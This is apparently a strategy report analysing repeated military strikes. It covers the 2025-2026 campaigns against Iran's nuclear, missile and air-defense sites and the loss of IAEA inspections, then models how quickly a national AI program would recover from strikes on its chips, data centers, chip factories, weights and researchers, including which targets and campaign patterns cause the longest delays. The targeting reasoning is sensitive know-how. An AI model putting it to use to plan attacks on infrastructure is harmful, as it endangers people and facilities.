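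Before striking Iran openly, the United States and Israel used cyberattacks to disrupt its nuclear facilities, and Israel killed several leading nuclear scientists. Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent after the sabotage at Natanz in April 2021, and that uranium has since become the hardest part of the program to deal with.

### The sequence of strikes

On June 13, 2025, Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iranian military and nuclear sites, and the United States joined in by striking the nuclear sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating at the time.

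The second round began on February 28, 2026, while Iran and the United States were negotiating over the nuclear program. It was far larger than a strike meant to delay a program. American and Israeli forces hit hundreds of targets across Iran, killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and attacked Natanz again. The stated American aims included bringing down the government and keeping Iran from getting a bomb. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and American allies in the region, and closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping.

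The ceasefire that began on April 8 did not end the strikes. AP's *US launches new strikes on Iran* (2026) describes a second round of American airstrikes early on June 11, after President Trump had warned that Iran would "pay the price" for stalled negotiations. Iran responded with strikes on Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan. Six days later, the two presidents signed a memorandum to end the war. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), the memorandum called for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and waived American-backed sanctions so that Iran could immediately sell its oil freely. The ceasefire collapsed on July 8, after Iran attacked commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and American strikes continued into September.

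Trump then promised not to attack Iran before the midterm elections of November 3, according to *US launches limited strikes on Iran's targets* (2026) from Prensa Latina, the Cuban state news agency. But American forces struck before election day. A senior official quoted in CBS News' *U.S. strikes Iranian targets* (2026) said that Iran had fired at an American aircraft. On November 6 the United States destroyed what Trump called "a little bit of an anti-aircraft device", according to AP's *US military carries out new targeted strikes on Iran* (2026). On November 17 it struck a missile site on Qeshm Island in the Strait of Hormuz. The US military described that strike as a response to Iranian attacks, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. strikes Iran again* (2026).

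By early December the two countries had neither reached a settlement nor resumed full-scale bombing. In *Трамп назвал условие возобновления ударов по Ирану*, a report by the Russian state broadcaster, Popov (2026) writes that Trump told Fox News he wanted any deal to be long-term and that the United States would otherwise strike again.

The timing of these attacks has little to do with how fast the nuclear program was recovering. Even by the Pentagon's lowest estimate of the delay caused by the June 2025 strikes, the second campaign came four months before that delay ran out. Trump said in February 2026 that Iran had restarted its nuclear program, although he had earlier called the program "obliterated". The June strikes followed stalled talks, and those of July and November 17 followed Iranian fire. The strikes on rebuilt air defenses best fit the definition of a repeated-strike policy,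 because there the United States was responding to recovery itself.

### What the attackers claimed and what came out later

The early claims about each round have mostly given way to less favorable figures.

| Round and target | Early claim | Later finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025, nuclear program | A delay of "many years" (Israel Atomic Energy Commission) or one to two years (Pentagon) | Time needed to build a bomb up from three to six months to about nine months to a year (US intelligence) |
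| Spring 2026, nuclear program | Enriched uranium entombed (Trump) | Limited new damage (US intelligence, May 2026) |
| 2026, ballistic missiles | Arsenal down from 2,500 to 1,000 at most, and large-scale production delayed by several years | At least 1,700 missiles in November, with about 50 more a month |
| 2025 and 2026, air defenses | Most systems destroyed or severely degraded (US officials) | New systems under construction, some of which the United States has struck |

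The intelligence estimate of nine months to a year is the time Iran would need to build a bomb once it set out to do so, not a prediction of when it will have one. If Iran had set out as soon as the bombing stopped in June 2025, it would have had a bomb between March and June 2026. Nothing suggests that it had one by then. Either Iran has not tried, or the work is slower than the agencies thought, or Iran has hidden it well.

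This also makes the setback hard to calculate. Before June 2025 Iran was only three to six months from a bomb by the same estimate, and it had not built one. If its leaders had meant to stay at that distance indefinitely, the strikes did not delay a bomb, though they lengthened the warning the attackers would get if those leaders changed their minds. If Iran was about to start building one, the strikes may have delayed it by much more than six months, because Iran seems to have held off since. The dispute over Osirak depended on the same unknown.

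The second campaign was much bigger than the first but added little to the delay, because the first had already wrecked the large enrichment plants. An assessor should check which targets remain before expecting each round of strikes to add as much delay as the last.

### The enrichment plants

The evidence on the enrichment plants is the most favorable to the attackers. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in October 2026 that Iran was not repairing its damaged nuclear sites. By then the three plants had been out of action for 16 months. Eisenstadt thought Iran might regain significant enrichment capability within a year or two of a strike, and recovery at the known plants has so far taken longer than a year.

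Grossi was talking about the sites that the attackers had damaged, so his statement doesn't conflict with satellite images of work at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz, and at Parchin, a military complex southeast of Tehran. The images don't show that Iran is enriching uranium at either place. But Iran can leave the damaged sites in ruins while it builds somewhere better protected, as Iraq did after 1981, so an attacker can't measure recovery by counting repairs at the buildings it bombed.

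Inspectors have never seen a fourth enrichment plant, which Iran declared to the IAEA on June 12, 2025. The agency planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan that the attackers bombed, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but a senior diplomat said its location and condition remained unknown. In a confidential report of November 2026, the IAEA said it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

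The fourth plant may be an empty hall or rubble. But if it has working centrifuges, the figure of three destroyed plants overstates what the strikes achieved. The estimate for enrichment should therefore give a recovery time of at least 16 months for the known plants and no recovery time for the fourth.

### The stock of enriched uranium

Iran's most highly enriched uranium is a different problem, because bombing a tunnel does not get rid of the uranium inside. The usual figure for the stock, 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, is an estimate for June 13, 2025, the day the bombing started, though news reports still give it in the present tense. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) cites an IAEA report of September 1, 2026, in which the agency says it cannot establish the stock's current size, composition or location.

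Grossi said in March 2026 that a significant amount of the uranium was probably in the tunnels at Isfahan. Trump has described it as entombed. If he is right, the strikes delayed Iran's use of it by the time it would take to dig it out, which may not be long. In April Trump proposed that the United States and Iran dig it up together and remove it, so he evidently did not think the bombs had destroyed it.

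The stock also means that Iran could build a first bomb long before it restores its enrichment industry. Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is in the early stages, and uranium at 60 percent is technically close to the 90 percent used in weapons, so Iran might need only a small plant that is easy to hide.

The June memorandum would have dealt with this directly by having the uranium diluted, or mixed with less enriched material. Iran would then have had to enrich it again before using it in a weapon. No strike has affected the stock as much as that clause would have, but the ceasefire collapsed three weeks after the signing.

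### Missiles, drones and air defenses

Iran's missile forces have recovered faster than its enrichment plants. Western officials said in the fall of 2026 that missile factories had survived the bombing and that Iran had refilled its stocks. Their account fits Cregor's November figures but not the earlier claim that Iran had at most 1,000 missiles left.

Production can't explain the difference. The war was then less than nine months old, so at 50 missiles a month Iran could have built at most 450. Unless its factories were working faster earlier in the year, Iran must have had at least 1,250 missiles left at its lowest point, even if it fired none afterward. It is more likely that the first count was too low. Analysts may, for example, have written off missiles in blocked tunnels that Iran later dug out.

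President Trump, by contrast, insists that the US military remains in control of the conflict with a battered Iran, AP reports, and he called the November 6 strike "minor". He told reporters that American forces had knocked out the new air-defense device "in about 15 minutes, maybe five". The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Iran may well be much weaker than it was in 2025 and still be rebuilding. But we can infer little about the missile factories from the ease of destroying one exposed device. To hold the arsenal at 1,700 without stopping production, the attackers would have to destroy about 600 missiles a year, and more if Iran hides them well.

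Drones are harder to count than ballistic missiles, and the best evidence about them is that Iran still uses them. It retaliated with drones and rockets after one of the American attacks of 2026. An estimate of how many drones an attacker had destroyed would be of little use without an equally good estimate of how many Iran could still make.

Repeated strikes have worked best against air defenses. American officials expected Iran to rebuild them over time, and according to AP's account of November 6, the United States struck a new system soon after Iran built it. Radars and launchers have to stand in the open to be of much use, so the attacker can watch their construction and choose when to strike. Each successful strike also makes the next one on any other target safer. This advantage lasts only as long as the United States keeps aircraft nearby and is willing to use them every few weeks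 or months.

### How the inspectors lost access

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its inspection agreement. Inspectors were still working in the country, and their estimate of the uranium stock dates from the next day. After the bombing, Iran let them visit the undamaged facilities but not the damaged ones. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said that they could not return to those sites until the IAEA condemned the strikes and set rules for attacked facilities.

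In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that normal inspections had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and acts of aggression. The agency could no longer confirm whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium, although it reported no evidence that Iran was making a weapon. The second campaign then began, and by mid-September inspectors had had virtually no access to any Iranian nuclear facility for six months, as Grossi warned in Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026).

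Access seemed close only once, a week after the June memorandum, when Grossi said that inspections were "going to happen" (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026). Two weeks later, the ceasefire was over. In September he told the IAEA's board that the lack of information was a "serious proliferation concern" (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA's Grossi*). In October he took the matter to the UN Security Council and called access Iran's legal obligation (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In the quarter before the board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant, which the strikes had not damaged.

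Murphy reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany said at that meeting that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning, and accused Iran of "stonewalling". *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Iran cited security concerns and an American reward offer. The United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and scientists, and its military publicized the offer on the day of the November 6 strike.

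Iran's refusal also hides whatever it may be doing, so its stated reasons deserve some suspicion. But Iran is right that a government expecting another attack has good reason to keep out anyone whose reports would show what survived the last one. Repeated strikes can therefore deprive the attacker of the information it needs to decide whether and where to strike again. Inspectors had much better access to Iraq after 1991, but Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions that would be lifted only if it cooperated.

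Some of this knowledge will remain lost even if the inspectors return. Inspectors keep track of nuclear material by measuring it, sealing it and checking it again at short intervals, so that they can show none has gone missing. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge, and the four governments told the board that the agency had lost it for a year and a half. If inspectors returned, they could weigh the uranium that Iran showed them, but they could not easily prove that Iran had no more.

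If inspectors found 400 of the 441 kilograms, the missing 41 might be scattered under a collapsed tunnel, or Iran might have moved it to a hidden site. The whole stock would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, so the missing tenth would be enough for roughly one. Inspectors also couldn't easily work out how many centrifuges Iran had moved or built in the meantime. An attacker with this much doubt would have to either accept the risk or keep bombing suspicious sites without knowing what was in them.

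### Yacoubian's case against repeated strikes

The fullest argument that the policy will fail against Iran is *Why “Mowing the Grass” Won’t Work in Iran*, by Mona Yacoubian, who directs the Middle East program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which published it. She wrote it during the 2026 war, after Trump raised the possibility of returning for "spot hits" once the main fighting ended. She warns that such hits could easily turn into a lasting low-intensity conflict interrupted by more intense rounds.

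Yacoubian starts from a limit that Inbar and Shamir had put on their own doctrine when they wrote that Iran needed separate treatment. Iran has more than 90 million people, a stock of highly enriched uranium and, since the war, de facto control of the Strait of Hormuz. The attackers can't destroy all its missiles and drones, so it will always have enough left to hit ships, airports and energy plants around the Gulf when it feels seriously threatened. Even a badly weakened Iran could do great economic harm that way. The attacker bears this harm in every round, whereas Hamas could rarely do anything comparable to Israel before 2023.

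Yacoubian expects repeated attacks to convince Iran's leaders that only a nuclear weapon, even a crude one, can protect them, and thinks they may already be convinced.

Judging by the November count, the prediction about missiles has held. Events also support the prediction about retaliation, though less clearly. In June, Iran answered American strikes by attacking three neighboring countries, as Yacoubian would expect, but in July and November the Iranian attacks came first and the American strikes followed. This pattern resembles the exchanges that Berman and colleagues measured in Gaza, where each side responded to the other, more than a program of upkeep that one side runs on its own schedule. That makes it harder to tell what any single strike provoked and harder to limit the policy.

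The nuclear prediction remains untested. Iran had shown no sign of building a bomb by early December, and Grossi's statement that it was not repairing the damaged sites is mild evidence against a rush to build one. But a government that had decided on a bomb after two bombing campaigns would work in secret, and nobody can now inspect the places where it might do so. Israel missed Iraq's secret program for most of the 1980s, even though inspectors visited the country regularly. The lack of evidence therefore only weakly supports either side.

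Yacoubian's title is also stronger than the argument supports. The strategy Yacoubian criticizes consists mainly of strikes on missiles and drones, and whether it "works" depends on what the attacker wants. If the goal is to remove Iran's threat to its neighbors, the record so far supports Yacoubian. A government that wants only to keep Iran's large enrichment plants shut has had a year and a half of success.

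### The case for continuing

The strongest opposing case rests on two arguments discussed earlier. Inbar calls for harder and more frequent force, while Eisenstadt argues more carefully that a delay need only last until something else ends the program. On Eisenstadt's reasoning, a government should keep striking as long as the time gained from each round outweighs the drawbacks, and should use that time to bring about a better outcome.

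Iran since 2025 is a fairer test of Inbar's advice than Gaza was. The attackers left only eight months between two major campaigns and later struck rebuilt defenses almost as soon as they appeared. The large enrichment plants stayed shut and the air defenses remained weak, but the attackers still don't know where the uranium is, and the missile stocks grew while the strikes continued. More frequent attacks help against large, fixed targets that are slow to rebuild, but do little about material that a few trucks can move.

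Eisenstadt's argument has had an unusually favorable test, because a great deal happened during the delay. The United Nations reimposed sanctions in September 2025, Iran's currency collapsed that December, mass protests followed, and in February the attackers killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Any of these events might have led Iran to change course. But the government survived them all, Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him, and the uranium remained in Iran. Seventeen months is still short compared with the ten years between the Osirak strike and the Gulf War, so a defender of the argument can fairly reply that it is too early to judge.

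The June memorandum is the strongest evidence that the time gained could be used. Within a week of American strikes, Iran agreed to dilute its uranium. A defender of the strikes would say they helped, but Iran may have signed because Washington had also made a major concession on oil sanctions. The agreement did not last long enough to show whether Iran would have kept its side.

By November, Qatar had proposed a smaller deal, officials in the region told AP. It would begin with two days of trust-building steps. On the first day, the United States would lift its blockade of Iranian ports and release some frozen funds, and Iran would admit inspectors to the bombed sites. On the second, Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and talks on the uranium would follow. Iran was reviewing the proposals but would not negotiate over its nuclear program until Washington had met several conditions, including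 an end to sanctions and compensation for war damage. The first day's exchange would be more useful to the attackers than another strike on an air-defense site, because inspections would begin to show what their earlier strikes had achieved.

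## Estimating how fast an AI program would recover

Iran's three known enrichment plants were still out of action 16 months after the first bombing. An AI program would probably recover sooner, because the industry that supplies it is growing much faster and because bombs cannot reach some of what it needs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expresses doubt that eliminating a rival's AI program is feasible. No government has yet tried, so an estimate of the delay has to start with how long each part of the program would take to replace.

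### Chips

The time a program needs to replace lost chips depends largely on how fast the world's factories make them. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total in use grows at the same rate, the chips delivered over the next year will have 1.5 times the computing power of all those in use today. A country that lost all its AI chips but kept receiving its usual share of deliveries would, within a year, have 50% more computing power than before the attack.

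The deliveries might stop if suppliers refused to sell, other buyers outbid the struck country, or the attacker also damaged the factories. China would be in a weaker position than the United States. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one, and American export controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy. A Chinese program that lost its chips would depend on smuggling and on domestic factories that produce far less.

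### Buildings and power

New chips are useless without a building, cooling and electricity. The Carnegie Endowment reports that America's biggest technology companies are spending about $670 billion in one year on computing clusters, and that grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly limit construction. A government under attack could waive permits and ration electricity, but it would still have to wait for transformers and generating equipment, and the delay would depend on whichever item took longest to replace.

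The owner may not have to rebuild at the same place, or at all. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a developer can move training to another facility, spread it over several sites or put data centers underground. They criticize a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who expect states to deter each other from racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. A defender of the proposal replied in print that projects needing a vast concentration of compute remain open to severe disruption. Both can be right for now, since a developer can disperse its training only if it has other suitable sites.

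In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and a third in Bahrain, in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, calls these the first deliberate physical attacks on private data centers in military history, but gives no figures for the damage or the repair times. An assessor should find out when each building returned to full capacity, because that is the closest available measurement of how long a damaged data center takes to recover.

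The date Amazon's customers got their services back would be much less useful. A cloud company can restore a service by sending the work to another region while the damaged building is still in ruins, so a short outage is weak evidence of how fast the company can rebuild. A training program needs thousands of closely linked chips, and a region with enough spare capacity for a bank's website may have none for training. But outages can also make a strike look worse than it is, because a few hours offline is a serious problem for a bank, while a training run that lasts months can resume from its last saved state. The three Gulf sites were also a small part of Amazon's network, so the company had plenty of other buildings, engineers and spare parts, which a program that had lost 90 percent of its compute would not have.

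Defenders are also learning from such attacks. Balents describes a planned Pentagon cloud system that spreads computing across many places. If AI developers do the same, a second round of strikes will destroy a smaller share of their compute than the first.

### Weights

The weights of a large model fit on a few hard drives, so a developer can easily keep copies in several places. The strongest models are the most exposed, because a company that fears theft may keep few copies of a model it hasn't released. Even so, losing them would not set a program back far. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed how Anthropic's models have progressed, and a Chinese news report on the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. The best unreleased model in November scored 186.3, and the best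 released one, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Another unreleased model had reached 181.8 in September. By that measure, a company that lost all its unreleased models and nothing else would fall back about two months.

A program that lost even its released models could download another developer's open-weight model, whose weights anyone may copy. Epoch AI finds that such models trail the best closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, though the gap may be wider in other fields. A program can run a few copies of a downloaded model on a small fraction of the chips it would need to train one.

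Stolen files could make recovery even faster. Parrack warns that a rival could erase much or all of the American lead "overnight" by stealing weights, copying secret methods or distilling American models (training its own model on their answers). Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. CNAS (2026) advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) if China builds it first.

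An attacker that keeps advancing its own AI may speed up the recovery of the program it struck, because that program can distill or steal the attacker's models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that if American companies voluntarily slowed down, their weaker models would give Chinese companies less to distill and less worth stealing. A strike on Chinese data centers doesn't reduce what Chinese companies can gain in these ways unless the attacker also protects its own secrets.

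### Methods

Most recent AI progress seems to come from better methods, which survive a strike. According to 机器之心, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. Radar Digital reports in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

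An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take one chip about 8,000 years and 100,000 chips about a month. A program that lost 900,000 of its million chips could therefore still complete a run of that size in about a month.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, which makes it more impressive. But Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that it describes only "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more. The final training run is also only part of the work. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Developers in a heavily damaged program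 might therefore be able to repeat what they already know how to do, but take much longer to discover anything new.

Surviving weights and methods are more useful together than separately. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. A program that kept a good base model could continue improving it with reinforcement learning without repeating the first stage, though this also needs a lot of compute.

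Better methods also reduce the amount of compute that an attacker can safely leave standing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) considers this problem for a treaty that limits large clusters of chips. Historically, the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year, so the minimum size of cluster that inspectors watch must fall just as fast. At that rate, a dangerous model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. An attacker trying to keep a rival below a fixed level of capability would have to find and destroy ever smaller clusters, and eventually the rival could reach that level with ordinary computers.

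### People

AI researchers who survive a strike can work from almost anywhere with a connection to a data center. Killing researchers would remove unwritten know-how, but many companies and universities in several countries have people with similar skills. A program could therefore probably replace most of those killed faster than Iran could replace a senior weapons scientist.

Compute is also replacing some researchers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. As that happens, strikes on chips will set the program back more and strikes on researchers less, because AI running on those chips will be doing the researchers' work.

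### A first estimate

Suppose that a program's effective compute grows G-fold a year and a strike destroys a share x of its compute. The program keeps 1 − x of its effective compute, because the strike leaves its algorithms intact. If it goes on growing at the same rate, it regains its old level after t years, where:

(1 − x) · G^t = 1, which gives t = −ln(1 − x) / ln G

The program then stays t years behind its original schedule, so under these assumptions the setback and the recovery time are the same.

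G is hardware growth multiplied by efficiency growth. Epoch AI's figure gives 2.5 for hardware. Estimates of efficiency growth vary much more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), also by Ho and colleagues, estimates about sixfold a year. MIRI's own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 gives 16-fold to 60-fold a year for "catch-up" progress, the rate at which developers learn to match an existing capability with less compute.

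| Yearly gain in efficiency | G | Delay if 50% is destroyed | Delay if 90% is destroyed | Delay if 99% is destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.5 | 9 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| 3-fold | 7.5 | 4 months | 14 months | 27 months |
| 6-fold | 15 | 3 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 16-fold | 40 | 2 months | 7 months | 15 months |
| 60-fold | 150 | 2 months | 6 months | 11 months |

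The threefold and sixfold rows best fit a program that is trying to build something nobody has built, because it needs new discoveries. The catch-up rates may better fit a program that is behind, because it can follow others. An attacker should therefore expect a strike to delay a lagging rival less than it would delay the leader.

The table also shows that a few surviving sites can greatly shorten the delay. At sixfold efficiency growth, destroying half the compute delays the program by three months. Going from 90 to 99 percent adds another ten months, as much as the first 90 percent did, but the attacker has to find nearly all of the small clusters.

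Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* implies a somewhat longer delay. It estimates that having ten times as much compute as a rival is worth a lead of one to two years. A program that loses 90 percent of its compute is left with a tenth of what it had, so by this estimate it would be set back one to two years. In the formula, that delay corresponds to a G of between about 3 and 10, which is slower growth than the newer efficiency estimates imply.

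If each strike delayed the program by ten months, the whole series would cost about 23 times as much as a single strike, according to the cost formula given earlier.

### How supply and research change the estimate

The formula assumes that new chips arrive in proportion to what the program has left. In practice, a strike may not affect chips already on order. Suppose a program has 100 units of compute and expects to have 250 in a year. A strike destroys 90 units, but the 150 on order still arrive. The program has 160 units after one year, 36 percent below plan, and is 14 percent below plan after two years, so a delay that starts at several months keeps shrinking.

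The formula also assumes that research continues at its old pace even with far less compute. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can run more experiments at once but cannot divide the work perfectly. This is close to a square-root rule (the square root of 3.5 is 1.87). Under that rule, a program left with a tenth of its planned compute would do research at about a third of its planned speed.

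The next table combines these two assumptions for a strike that destroys 90 percent of the compute, with hardware growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency sixfold. It shows how long the program would take to regain the old level, then how far the strike would set back a goal that was a year away when the strike came.

| Supply of new chips | Research at full speed | Research slows with compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
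| As planned | 5 months, then 2 months | 6 months, then 5 months |
| Also down 90% | 10 months, then 10 months | 19 months, then 29 months |
| None at all | 15 months, then 22 months | Never |

The same initial damage can therefore delay a goal that was a year away by as little as two months, or mean that the program never reaches it. The "never" entry results from assuming that the sixfold yearly gain depends on growing compute. With a fixed number of chips, discoveries come more and more slowly, and the program levels off at about a third of its old effective compute. A real program would probably find some chips or a way around the problem, so "never" is better read as a very long delay.

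An assessor should first ask whether an attacker could keep new chips from arriving, and only then count how many data centers it could destroy. If chips arrive as planned, even a 90 percent loss of compute hardly delays a goal that was a year away. For the same reason, cutting electricity alone may accomplish little. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) observes that installed compute keeps growing while a developer pauses, so the developer resumes with more of it. At these growth rates, a power cut that stopped all research for six months, but not chip deliveries, would delay the program by only about four months.

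Scale can make the loss worse than the formula's estimate. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements in algorithms help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave the same benefit as running its predecessor with about six times as much compute in runs of 10^15 operations, and 28 times as much in runs of 10^17.

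If current methods behave the same way, a program forced to make its training runs ten times smaller would also lose about half its efficiency. Its effective compute would fall 22-fold instead of tenfold, and the delay at sixfold efficiency growth would rise from 10 months to 14. The program could avoid the efficiency loss by running the same large training job on fewer chips for longer.

A proposal for slowing AI without violence offers a check on the second column. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use no more than 15 percent of their compute to make models more capable. It estimates that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by about a year. In its example, a company had been using 64 percent for this work, so the cap removes 77 percent of its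 research compute. The simple formula predicts a six-month delay for that loss. With research slowing as well, the prediction is 10 months to regain the old level and 16 months for a goal a year away. The paper's estimate fits the prediction with slower research better, although the 64 percent is only an illustration.

### A simulation of strikes on American and Chinese compute

A 2026 simulation replaces these constant growth rates with detailed forecasts of American and Chinese compute. It treats two milestones as thresholds, an AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers and superintelligence, and expresses each as an amount of effective compute. The simulation then works as follows:

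1. It takes a forecast of worldwide compute by Romeo Dean and divides it between the countries using Epoch AI's records of large clusters. China's share starts at about 14 percent and falls to 9 percent by the time of the strike, as other countries close off some of its ways of getting chips.
2. It uses a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which more compute produces faster improvement in algorithms.
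3. It removes part of a country's compute and calculates how much later that country would reach each threshold.

The estimated delays range from roughly one to five years, depending on the kind of attack and when it happens. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, none of the estimates is longer than three years.

Attacks on the largest data centers alone had very little effect, even when they destroyed 90 percent of existing compute, because new chips made up the loss too quickly, as in the first row of the table above. Attacks on the chip factories alone had a peak effect almost ten times as large, because most of the compute a program will ever use does not exist yet. But attacks on the factories work only early on, before the program has installed most of the chips it needs to reach the threshold.

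Attacking the existing chips and the factories together did not raise the peak delay much, but strikes remained effective for longer. A program that has lost its existing chips depends more on future ones, so damage to the factories hurts it more. The largest delays by far came from a continuing campaign that first destroyed 90 percent of the compute and then 90 percent of whatever the country added each month. This is the closest the simulation comes to a repeated-strike policy, though the strikes come every month instead of every one or two years. Few governments could keep up attacks at that rate without fighting a full war.

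The simulation's results depend most on what the target's government does with the surviving compute. The government can seize chips that companies use for other purposes and give them to the leading developer. In the simulation, giving the developer 90 percent of the surviving compute nearly eliminated the delay from the combined attack on data centers and factories. After the lighter attacks on factories alone, the developer could end up ahead of its original schedule.

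A government could offset some or all of a leading developer's losses by giving it most of the compute that survives a strike. If the developer has a quarter of the country's compute and a strike destroys half of the total, it would normally keep 12.5 percent of the old total. If the government gives it 90 percent of the surviving compute, it gets 45 percent of the old total, or 1.8 times what it had before the attack. If the strike destroys 90 percent of the total, the same policy leaves the developer with 9 percent, about a third of what it had before. In that case, a developer that started with a tenth of the country's compute would lose only a tenth of its own.

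An attacker could speed up the program it meant to slow if it ignores the possibility that the target's government will seize other projects' compute for the program. But a government can seize the same compute only once, so seizure helps the target much less after a second round of strikes. If one project already has most of the country's compute, seizure helps little even after the first round.

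Some of the simulation's other assumptions make the delays look too short. It assumes that the target builds as fast as it had planned before the attack, but investors and insurers would probably avoid new data centers after seeing others destroyed, and the government would have to be willing to pay instead. The simulation also leaves out the loss of researchers and any damage to the wider economy. But an attacker would have to destroy several dozen sites to achieve the larger delays, and any site it missed would shorten them.

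The simulation and the proposal to cap research compute both use Dean's forecasts and rely on the AI Futures Project's view that AI will soon speed up its own development. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent estimates. If algorithms improve more slowly than that group expects, strikes would delay the program longer. The finding that steady supply undoes the damage seems more reliable, because it also follows from the simple calculation and assumes only the current growth in chip sales.

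Strikes would be most effective while most of the necessary chips remain unbuilt, but the attacking government would then have little evidence that the program was dangerous. By the time it had that evidence from powerful models, the supply of new chips would matter less, and it would have to destroy the chips its rival had already installed.

### Delays that shrink as research speeds up

A repeated-strike policy depends on the later delays as well as the first, and AI research may be accelerating. AP (2026), citing an analysis by the independent evaluation group METR, reports that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as it was a year earlier. Outsiders cannot easily check the evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also says that researchers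 at both organizations remain uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence.

OpenAI's figures are also ambiguous. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that text prediction by OpenAI's models has improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but the models' measured capabilities have not accelerated as much.

If research did become twice as fast, efficiency would grow 36-fold a year instead of sixfold, because each year would bring two years' worth of progress. A strike that destroyed 90 percent of the compute would then delay the program by about six months instead of ten. If research speed doubled again before each further strike, the delays would shrink so quickly that they would never add up to more than about two years. Repeated doubling is an extreme assumption, but even a single doubling would force the attacker to strike almost twice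 as often.

Heavy use of AI in research would partly help the attacker, because a strike on the chips would also remove many of the AI systems doing the research. In the version where research slows with compute and new supply falls by 90 percent, doubling research speed still shortens recovery, but only from 19 months to 13.

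## Deciding what would trigger a strike, and whether it could be seen

If research speeds up, an attacker has to strike more often and has less time to notice that the next strike is due. A standing policy therefore needs a trigger, an observable level of recovery at which the attacker strikes again. The attacker cares how far the program is from the threshold, but it can act only on what it sees, such as a new building or a shipment of equipment, and these may be poor evidence of that distance.

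Iran's rebuilt radars gave the United States a good trigger, but its enriched uranium offered none once inspectors lost access.

### Two kinds of mistake

An attacker can err by striking a program that is not near the threshold (a false alarm) or by not striking one that is (a miss). Suppose the attacker loses 20 units of value by striking and would lose 100 if the program crossed the threshold. Suppose also that a program near the threshold will cross it unless the attacker strikes, and that a strike always stops it. The attacker should then strike whenever it thinks the chance that the program is near the threshold exceeds 20/100, or 20 percent.

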